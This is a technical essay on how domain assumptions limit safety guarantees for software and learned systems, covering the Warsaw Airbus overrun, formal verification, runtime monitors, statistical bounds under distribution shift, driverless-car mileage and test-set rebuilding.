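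Leyman tried to weigh these causes with a model of the landing, based partly on estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The model gave a stopping distance of 3,160 metres, compared with the 2,830 metres that Leyman took as available. With everything else unchanged, removing the delay in braking reduced the stopping distance to 2,745 metres, and keeping the extra airspeed within the airline's limit reduced it to 2,700. Either change would have been just enough. Reducing the tailwind to the permitted 10 knots gave 2,955 metres, which was still too long. Because the model was approximate and the margins were only about 100 metres, these figures do not identify a single cause, and Leyman thought it was not worth trying to find one.

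A domain assumption can depend on an organisation outside the design team. Leyman calculated that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots, which left a margin of 8 knots for gusts. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left 3. An engineer who tested the system against its specification would have had no reason to check the airline's manual.

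Unlocking the devices sooner was not enough for Airbus to fix the assumption. The commission recommended studying an emergency override, but then the requirement to keep the devices locked in flight, which had been met at Warsaw, would depend on pilots never using the override in the air. Leyman mentions that the later A330 and A340 accepted one main gear and the nose gear as evidence of a landing. At Warsaw, the nose gear touched down three seconds after the right wheels, so that rule would have cut the nine-second delay by about six seconds.

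### How often the requirements are at fault

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT, considers accidents like this one typical. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She based this on the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen in 40 years. None involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements, so she concluded that formal verification would not have prevented any of them.

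*The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of one of Leveson's papers, describes three lost spacecraft. One, the first Ariane 5 rocket, exploded while running guidance software reused from Ariane 4. The software had been safe on the older rocket, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number became too large for the space the program allowed it. The specification had stayed the same although the rocket had changed. Another, the Mars Polar Lander, had touchdown sensors that engineers knew would give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The most likely explanation for its loss is that the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines during the descent. This would be the reverse of the Warsaw failure, because a sensor indicated ground contact while the craft was still in the air.

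The Mars Climate Orbiter fits the claim less well. It was lost because ground software produced figures in imperial units when the interface specification called for metric, which looks like a failure to meet a specification. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, is another difficult case. Jackson lists it as an example of "relatively straightforward programming errors" and cites an investigation that Leveson herself wrote with Clark Turner.

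Leveson's "virtually all" is an expert's judgement, not a measured rate. It depends heavily on how investigators classify a fault. When other people blame a program's logic, Leveson traces the flaw back to inadequate requirements. An investigator can almost always do this, because for nearly any harmful behaviour one can think of a requirement that would have ruled it out. Her hundreds of cases are also accidents that came to a safety specialist's attention, and the column does not tabulate them.

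A study by Robyn Lutz (1993) provides more systematic evidence from errors that engineers found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of the study, reports that missing requirements were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors involving the recognition of requirements. It also describes developers working with mistaken assumptions about the environment in which their software would run. These errors were found before they could cause accidents and come from only two projects, so they do not establish Leveson's "virtually all". They do support the weaker conclusion that a team that checks only its code will miss a large class of dangerous faults.

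### Modelling the environment of an AI system

Computer scientists who verify programs include assumptions about the world in their formulas. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the task as showing that E, M ⊨ P, which means that the system M has the desired property P whenever the assumptions E about its environment hold. With AI, the difficulty is in writing down those assumptions.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) explains why engineers need to state what they assume about a system's surroundings. When engineers verify the software that connects a computer to a printer, they know exactly which signals can pass between the two. They may not know what the printer will do, so their model lets it do anything within broad limits, including things no real printer does. If the software is correct even then, it is correct with a real printer. This method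 fails for an automated car in rush-hour traffic. Nobody can list all the relevant features of the street, and if the model allows other drivers to do anything, the verifier will report many collisions that would never happen.

Developers can instead learn a model of human drivers from data, as Seshia and colleagues did with people in driving simulators. The model then depends on how much data they collect and which features they record. Seshia and colleagues want any uncertainty in such a model to appear explicitly in the verification.

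Learned components are also hard to specify. Nobody can define precisely what a pedestrian looks like, as a specification for a camera system would require. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This is easier to state, but showing that the car meets the requirement still depends on an assumption about how reliably the camera system detects objects.

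Godfrey and colleagues point out that for learned systems S itself becomes informal, because developers can show only that the system usually behaves as specified. A little probability shows what follows. W and S together entail R, so R can fail only when W is false or the system violates S. The chance of failure therefore has an upper limit:

P(R fails) ≤ P(W is false) + P(S is violated)

Suppose the system violates its specification once in a million uses, and the assumptions are false once in a thousand. The limit is then 0.001001. A perfect proof that the system meets S would reduce it only to 0.001, so improving the guarantee much further requires better evidence for W.

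The most ambitious plan of this type is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model is W, and the safety specification, despite its name, corresponds to R because it concerns effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the assurance they provide, from no explicit model, through simulators learned from data, to models fully audited by human experts or proved consistent with physical laws.

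Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody can make such world models accurate enough. Physics, chemistry and biology do not have complete sets of symbolic rules that a verifier could reason from. Even if they did, the verifier would need precise data about the world's initial state, which nobody could collect in most situations. Dickson therefore doubts that formal verification will, in the near future, give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI.

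Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this objection. They argue that a world model does not have to be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the application and the safety specification. It can also express uncertainty, for example by giving a range when nobody knows the exact probability. Jackson's lift example supports their view. The lift's designers can work without a theory of steel if they have a reliable limit on how far the car travels after the motor stops.

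The reply is convincing for lifts, and probably for many industrial machines, because a few measurable limits are enough to deduce the requirement. The reply is weaker, and Dickson's objection stronger, for systems that advise biologists or talk to millions of people. The possible harms are largest there, and they depend on living things and human choices. Wide ranges make a world model more likely to be true but a proof harder to find. If the ranges cover whatever people might do, the verifier will reject safe systems along with dangerous ones, as it would with Seshia and colleagues' model of traffic.

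In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a related design centred on uncertainty, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not pursue goals. Its world model would generate many theories to explain the data, and a second component would use those theories to answer questions. Such a system could serve as a guardrail, blocking another AI's action when the estimated chance of harm was too high. Relying on many theories reduces the damage when one of them is wrong, but not when all of them omit the same thing. The proposal is so far a research plan, and how often such shared omissions would occur has not been measured.

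### Checking assumptions while a system runs

Developers who cannot establish in advance that an assumption will always hold can arrange to detect when it fails. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee the specification and that the system can check efficiently during operation. Ideally, the assumptions would also be as weak as possible, so that the guarantee covers many situations. These aims can conflict, so developers may have to accept a stronger assumption because sensors can check it. By 2017, Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions automatically only in simple cases.

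In the railway crossing example, the system assumes that trains approach at less than 20 metres per second. To check this, engineers could place one sensor 600 metres from the crossing and another at 500 metres, with a timer as the monitor. If a train covers the 100 metres between the sensors in 5 seconds or less, it has broken the assumption. The fallback is to lower the gate immediately instead of waiting until the train is 200 metres away. The gate takes 10 seconds to lower, so the system now depends on the weaker assumption that trains travel at no more than 50 metres per second and do not speed up after the second sensor.

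A traffic light's specification assumes a power supply. Godfrey and colleagues' slides include a fallback for when that supply fails. Where power cuts are common, a battery can keep the light flashing red in every direction, so the intersection becomes an all-way stop. The fallback depends on a charged battery and on drivers who know what flashing red means, but not on the electricity grid.

A monitor without a dependable fallback may achieve nothing. During the approach to Warsaw, the cockpit instruments displayed the wind and the aircraft's ground speed, so the crew could see that the tailwind was above the limit and that one of the assumptions behind a safe landing had failed. The fallback was to go around, but no device connected the displayed reading to that decision. According to the Main Commission, the pilots discussed the change in the wind but did not act on it.

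For a learned system, an important assumption is that new inputs resemble the training data. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018) introduces and tests ODIN, a monitor for this assumption. ODIN slightly changes each picture, computes a score from the network's confidence, and rejects the picture if the score is too low. In one experiment, a network had learned to sort small pictures into ten categories of animals and vehicles, and the researchers mixed in pictures from a different collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for a simpler monitor that used the network's unadjusted confidence.

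Even with those low error rates, the monitor's usefulness depends on how often the assumption fails. Suppose a camera takes 100,000 pictures and 100 of them are unfamiliar. At the same rates, the monitor would catch about 96 of the unfamiliar pictures and miss 4. It would also reject 5% of the other 99,900, producing about 5,000 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, would be under 2%. A car could not pull over at every alarm, so its developers would have to choose a milder response, such as slowing down, or have the car wait for several alarms in a row, which would delay its response. Liang and colleagues also used some unfamiliar pictures to adjust ODIN's settings, so the 4.3% miss rate may not apply to pictures that are unfamiliar in some other way.

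A monitor also cannot check an assumption that nobody wrote down. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of an electronic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The computer cannot detect what the driver wants, so the specification requires it to release the brake when the engine speeds up. Engineers could monitor the engine-speed sensor and find that it works perfectly. But when the air conditioning starts on a hot day, the engine also speeds up, and the brake releases even though the driver does not want to set off.

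Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method of obstacle analysis is meant to find such cases during design. Analysts reverse an assumption, for example by supposing that the engine speeds up although the driver has not pressed the accelerator. They then look for anything that could cause this and ask experts how likely and how serious each cause would be. Once they have identified the air conditioning as a cause, they can add a condition to the specification or give the driver a button. The method makes the search more orderly, but it still requires someone who knows that air conditioning affects engine speed.

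Designers can also monitor the requirement itself, for example by checking whether an aircraft is slowing down as quickly as it should. This can reveal the effect of a false assumption, even one that nobody has thought of, but only after things have started to go wrong. At Warsaw, the pilot flying tried the wheel brakes soon after the right wheels touched the runway, found that they did not work, and asked the other pilot to help. But neither could override the lock on the spoilers and thrust reversers.

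## What test results imply about conditions that were not tested

Developers of a learned system usually cannot list all its domain assumptions, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Instead, they test it on a sample of cases and report how often it was wrong. To predict how it will do on other cases, they need an assumption about how those cases relate to the sample. Statisticians have worked out what developers can predict under several such assumptions.

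### What a random sample guarantees

Suppose a city replaces the metal detectors at its traffic lights with cameras and a program that decides whether a cyclist is waiting. Engineers pick 10,000 of the cameras' pictures at random, and people label each one with the correct answer. The program gets 380 wrong, so its measured error is 3.8%. Its true error is the share of all pictures from the same source that it would get wrong.

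An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general version. For error rates it becomes

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

where n is the number of test items. With n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t is 0.0136. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, or between 2.4% and 5.2%. To halve the margin they would need four times as many pictures.

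The bound holds for any program, however complicated, and any population size, provided that the engineers draw each item independently from the population they want to describe and fix the program before the test. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, explains what goes wrong when people reuse a test set. If the engineers compare 20 programs on the same pictures, one may get a flattering score by luck. The margin must widen from 1.4 points to 1.8 to hold for all 20 at once. If they design the second program after seeing the first one's score, information about the test has leaked into the design, and the simple calculation no longer applies. The textbook adds that the theoretical worst cases may be too pessimistic, which researchers have investigated by rebuilding well-known test sets.

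Nothing in the formula refers to any other city. If all the pictures come from one summer, a larger sample will give a more precise figure for that summer but no information about the winter.

### Reweighting the test results

Some differences between places are fairly easy to correct for. One is *covariate shift*, which *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between inputs and outputs stays fixed. For example, a second city's pictures may include more night scenes, but whether a given picture shows a cyclist doesn't depend on the city.

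Suppose that 9,000 of the test pictures show daytime scenes and 1,000 show night scenes. The program gets 180 of the daytime pictures wrong (2%) and 200 of the night pictures (20%). In the second city, half of all pictures are taken at night. To estimate the error there, the engineers give each test picture the weight

p_target(x) / p_source(x)

which is how common that kind of picture is in the second city divided by how common it is in the test. A daytime picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night picture gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted errors come to 100 for the day and 1,000 for the night. Dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated error of 11%, nearly three times the original figure.

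The engineers needed no labels from the second city, only the share of its pictures that are taken at night. But their estimate is less precise, because one night picture can now count as five, and Hoeffding's margin grows fivefold, to 6.8 points. Finer calculations give a narrower margin, but the estimate still depends mainly on 1,000 night pictures. The weights may also be wrong. If the second city has dimmer street lamps, its night pictures differ from the first city's, and weights based only on day and night will not correct for this.

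Reweighting fails when the target contains kinds of cases that the source never had. Suppose that 10% of the second city's pictures show snow, 50% show clear days and 40% show clear nights, and that the test included no snow. The weight for a snowy picture is 0.1 divided by zero, and there is no test picture to apply it to. The clear pictures contribute 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9% to the error. The snowy pictures add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the engineers can claim only that the error lies between 9% and 19%, before allowing for sampling error.

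Reweighting also fails when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. Reweighting EuroSCORE's 2001 heart surgery records to match the riskier patients of 2011 would probably have predicted a higher death rate, but the rate fell.

### A bound that allows the right answers to change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did without the assumption that inputs keep their meaning. They consider a program that developers train in a source domain and people use in a target domain. A domain consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the correct answers. One of their examples is a spam filter that developers train on the mail of many users and then give to a new one. For a program h, the bound is

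target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ

Here d measures the divergence between the two input distributions. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single program of the kind under consideration could achieve.

Ben-David and colleagues define the divergence d by comparing how often two programs of this kind disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap for any pair. A stricter measure would compare the distributions on every possible set of inputs, but nobody can estimate that reliably from a finite sample, and it would include differences that do not affect any of the programs.

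To prove the bound, let h* be the program that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree in the target at most ½d more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

| Term | What someone needs to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled cases from the source |
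| Divergence d | Unlabelled cases from both domains |
| Joint error λ | Labelled cases from both domains |

To estimate the divergence, engineers can mix unlabelled cases from the two domains and train a second program to tell which domain each case came from. If the best such program is wrong 45% of the time on each domain, then ½d is 0.10. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, ½d is 0.80, and the bound is nearly useless. Finding the best program is usually computationally infeasible. A weaker program makes the domains look more alike than they are, so the estimate can be too low to support a guarantee.

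The larger difficulty is λ. Suppose two people receive the same mix of mail, 30% of which is newsletters. One wants the newsletters and the other considers them spam. The divergence between their mail is zero, but a filter that works perfectly for the first person is wrong about 30% of the second person's mail. Any filter is wrong about each newsletter for one of them, so λ, the lowest combined error, is at least 0.30. No amount of unlabelled mail would reveal the problem. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a program from elsewhere.

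They tested the theory on a program that classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The target was clothing reviews, and the source data were reviews of other products. They treated λ as negligible because words of praise are much the same for any product. As the theory predicts, more distant sources gave higher error on clothing. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound did not rule out a program worse than guessing. The bound was useful for comparing sources, but it did not give a usable limit on the error.

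A small labelled sample from the target is often more useful than the bound. If the second city labels 500 randomly chosen pictures of its own, Hoeffding's inequality gives the error there to within 6.1 points, without any assumption about the first city.

### Carrying the result of a trial to another place

A randomised trial can show whether using a system improves an outcome in the place where the trial was held. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory, called *transportability*, of when such a result can be applied elsewhere. According to the summary in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), this requires an account of the relevant differences between the two settings and of the causal relationships that are the same in both. Depending on what is assumed about these, the trial and observations from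 the new setting may or may not be enough to determine the effect there.

Suppose a trial finds that a new traffic light controller shortens the average wait by 20 seconds in quiet hours and 5 seconds in busy ones. In the trial city, 80% of hours are quiet, so the average reduction is 17 seconds. In a second city, only 40% are quiet. If the controller has the same effect there in each kind of hour, the average reduction will be 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 seconds.

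The arithmetic is the same as for covariate shift, but whether to make the adjustment depends on why the cities differ. If the second city's streets are no busier, and its officials just call an hour busy at a lower level of traffic, the expected gain is still 17 seconds and the adjustment introduces an error. We can't tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right, so somebody has to find out how each city defines a busy hour.

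Some differences between the tested conditions and the conditions of use cannot be adjusted for. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis tests the model, clinicians and workflow together, and the clinicians may obtain missing information or correct the model's mistakes. If a rural clinic has no specialist to do this, reweighting the trial's patients to resemble the clinic's will not help, because no patient in the trial was treated without a specialist.

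### How many miles it takes to rule out a rare failure

When failures are rare, even a test under the right conditions may have to be very large. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

If F is the chance of a failure in any one mile, the chance of getting through a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. After n miles without a failure, the confidence C that the failure rate is no worse than F is

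C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's fatality rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would require about 275 million miles of driving without a death. Driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

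Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to show that the cars are no worse on this measure.

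All these figures assume that future miles resemble past ones. Multiplying R by itself n times treats every mile as equally dangerous, whether it is on an empty road at noon or a crowded one in the rain. When someone on a mailing list for safety engineers calculated what a fleet of 100 cars could show in a year, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added the condition that the cars be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. In a later discussion on the list, Philip Koopman, in his message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned against comparing cars in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. The assumption can also fail when a software update suddenly changes F.

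A crash rate measured in three cities can be wrong by a factor of two in a fourth. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used crash reports from Waymo's driverless taxis to estimate 2.90 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.15 in Austin. The pooled rate for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles would have predicted about 38 crashes in Austin over the period, but there were 74. The mileage for each city is estimated from Waymo's published totals, and the reports include minor crashes, so the figures are a poor guide to deaths.

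The calculation is therefore better at showing that a claim lacks evidence than at establishing the claim. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* described it as a check under the best possible conditions, "invariance of everything", which exposes claims that rest on far too little evidence. Even if every future mile is just like the past ones, a company with 10 million miles cannot show from mileage alone that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. With 275 million failure-free miles it could, but only under that same assumption.

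The contributor's own research is about how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from designing and checking the vehicle. This approach is closer to how companies work, but it requires separate evidence for the earlier confidence. The basic difficulty was known before driverless cars. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that Kalra and Paddock did not mention two aerospace analyses, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, that were almost 25 years older.

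### Looking for drift in unlabelled data

After release, engineers can check whether the inputs still resemble those in the test. Monitors such as ODIN check one input at a time. A drift test compares whole batches, so it can also detect a change in the mix of familiar inputs, such as a higher proportion of pictures taken at night.

One common way to check whether inputs have changed since the test is to compare a reference batch from that time with a recent batch from the field. Engineers compute a number that measures how different the batches are, such as how well a program can learn to tell them apart. Then they combine the batches, split them at random into two new ones and compute the number again, repeating this many times. If the original number is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, they conclude that the inputs have changed. When nothing has changed, the test gives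 a false alarm about 5% of the time.

This method is appealing because it does not need labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends such tests for medical systems, but separates them from tests of performance, which need labels that are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A hospital that uses a model to predict death within a year, for example, has to wait a year to find out whether a prediction was right.

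A change in conditions matters if it causes the system to make more mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if the average error since release exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. A drift test on inputs does not measure this error, and according to *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), much of the research on detecting shifts does not look for the ones that change performance.

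A detected shift can be harmless or even helpful. If the camera program moves to a city where 99% of pictures are taken by day, a drift test will raise an alarm, but the error will fall from 3.8% to about 2.2%. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, call harmless shifts benign and note that tests that ignore labels can raise false alarms on them. Large batches make such alarms more likely because they allow a test to detect trivial differences. With two batches of a million pictures, a test would almost certainly detect a rise in the share of daytime pictures from 90% to 90.2%, even though this rise changes the error by less than 0.04 percentage points.

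A harmful shift can also go undetected. If the owner of a mailbox starts to regard newsletters as spam, the filter's error jumps even though the mail hasn't changed. A test that looks only at the mail is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had happened. In a hospital, a new treatment could have the same effect by lowering the risk for patients whose records look just like last year's.

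Some newer methods look for signs of harm in the model's own behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues designed one, called CALD, for models that make predictions from tables of data. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to answer a set of familiar, labelled cases correctly while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict if the new batch resembles the familiar cases. If the batch is very different, the model can achieve both more easily, and its loss on the familiar cases (a measure of how badly it predicts them) ends up lower. An unusually low loss therefore triggers the alarm.

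In tests on 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods on harmful shifts and had the best balance on harmless ones. But the proof that the signal will appear applies only to very large shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. CALD uses no labels from the new batch, so it could not detect the change of mind about newsletters. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that a related method is similarly limited, with little power to detect one class of harmful shifts.

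An alarm that correctly detects a change in the data does not identify the cause. Camera pictures, for example, may have become darker because winter has come or because the lenses are dirty. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing the observed change on older, labelled data and measuring the model's performance there. Engineers must know whether the population changed or the data became faulty to do this. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating these two causes generally improved the estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. Where labels can be obtained, labelling a few hundred randomly chosen recent cases is a more direct way to check current performance.

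### Open-ended conversation

All these methods need a population that someone could, at least in principle, sample. The population is less clear for a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can converse about almost anything. A mathematician can define a probability distribution over every possible conversation and prove theorems about the average error under it. Mukundan and colleagues argue that this does not justify a guarantee for deployment, because specifying a distribution does not show that future conversations will follow it.

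We cannot infer from past conversations alone how future ones will be produced, because what people type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the task. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, and someone who gets a good answer may ask a harder question. Replacing the model therefore changes the inputs as well as the outputs.

The test may also differ from real use in ways unrelated to the questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a language model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, any of which can differ in deployment. Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples, but messages within a conversation depend on one another. Suppose a test uses 10,000 messages from 100 people, and the model handles either all of a person's messages well or none of them. The sample then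 carries only as much information as 100 independent messages, and the margin of error is 13.6 points instead of 1.4. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls for guarantees that remain valid under such dependence, and for monitoring after release to check whether they are still credible.

A company with millions of real conversations can sample from them instead of inventing a distribution. The sample supports a claim about last month's users talking to last month's model. To extend the claim to next month, the company has to assume that people will not change how they use the model. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary requests, but it is much less reasonable for people trying to make the model misbehave, because they will look for whatever the test missed.

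Mukundan and colleagues think that a bounded workflow may still justify assuming a distribution of inputs. For example, if a model only sorts a clinic's incoming letters by department, the clinic can sample those letters, and they depend little on the model's earlier answers. In more open settings, developers can test particular scenarios and analyse a range of plausible environments to support narrower claims, such as "The model refused in all 500 of these scenarios". That result does not establish a failure rate for public use. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, along with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries.

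Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give an example of a claim with stated boundaries. They certify the error rate of a language model that judges whether another model's answers are safe. Developers adapt an existing judge by changing very few numbers. In one case, the method reduced the description of the adaptation from 576 bits to 80. An 80-bit description allows only 2⁸⁰ possible adaptations, and a bound can cover all of them at once, just as it covered 20 programs tested on the same pictures. With 10,000 labelled answers, extending Hoeffding's inequality in this way gives a margin of about 5.4 points for 80 bits, compared with 14.2 for 576 bits. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter bound. Because it covers every possible adaptation, developers can train and certify the judge on the same data.

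The certificate is valid only while the model that produces the answers, its method of choosing words, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts all stay the same. If a change alters the mix of prompts and answers, the developers have to compute a new certificate. They control the first three, so they can record when any of them changes. The prompts come from users, so the developers must keep sampling and labeling new conversations to find out whether the judge still performs as certified.

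## Experiments that change the data or probe what a model has learned

Theoretical bounds are often too loose to predict how well a system will perform under new conditions, but researchers can measure its performance. They keep the trained model fixed, test it on different data and compare the new score with the old one. If they changed only one thing, that change caused the difference. They can also examine a model's learned representation to find out whether it would support tasks that the usual test leaves out.

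### Rebuilding two well-known test sets

The smallest change is to collect new data of the same kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. Developers had tuned one model after another on the same test pictures, which can inflate the scores.

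Recht and colleagues copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in about the same years as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the pictures that showed a named object. The new test sets contained 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

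Every model tested did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, chance could explain only about one point.

If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their ImageNet scores lay close to a straight line:

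new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 60% on the old pictures would score about 46% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 69%, so a lead of 20 points grew to about 22. On CIFAR-10 the slope was steeper, at 1.69. Recht and colleagues concluded that reusing the test sets had done less damage than people feared, although it might have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount.

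They suspected the choice of pictures instead. Some pictures are easier to recognise than others, and the share of workers who selected a picture roughly indicates how easy it is. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, each with a different selection rule.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
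|---|---|---|
| Match the selection rates of the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed wrongly labelled pictures. The description "Flickr photographs of the named objects" fits all three equally well, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. Developers who describe the conditions for their system this way may therefore leave much of its performance undetermined.

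Recht and colleagues also proposed a simple model of why the ranking survived. Each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, s. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Harder pictures raise μ and lower every score, but a classifier with a larger s still comes out ahead. They offered this as an illustration and not as the true explanation. It works only if a single number captures how the classifiers differ. The classifiers on the ImageNet line had original scores from 21% to 83% and dated from about 2018 or earlier, so the line is not direct evidence about newer models, or about models whose scores are nearly equal.

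### Collecting shifts that occur in practice

Recht and colleagues tried to avoid a distribution shift but still got a small one. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) set out to collect larger ones. They worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that users of such systems might encounter. One contains photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and the model has to identify animals at cameras it was not trained on. Another contains tissue slides from five hospitals, one of which is used only for testing.

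In other datasets, the same groups appear in training and testing but in different proportions, and researchers report the result for the group on which the model does worst. For example, a model that classified land use from satellite pictures was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa. A test with nine American pictures for every African one would have given an average of 53%, which would mislead an African planning office.

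On all ten datasets, models did substantially worse on the shifted data than on data like their training data, and training methods designed to cope with shifts did not close the gap. However, WILDS cannot show how often shifts cause harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which accuracy fell. They also list shifts they left out because accuracy did not fall appreciably, including one between locations in a dataset for recognising objects on the road.

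The effects of artificial changes, such as blurring a picture, are easier to interpret because nothing else changes. But Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models that withstand such changes can still fail when the data come from a different source. One training method that made models more robust on a standard picture dataset consistently made them less robust on satellite pictures. A developer who expects a new camera should therefore test with pictures from that camera rather than rely on results for blur.

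### Models that tie on the usual test

A developer often has to choose between models with nearly the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

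The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a forecast of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and remains infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people then grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts reveal only this difference. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early counts equally well, but the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. In the experiments, the fitted values depended on where the computer's search started.

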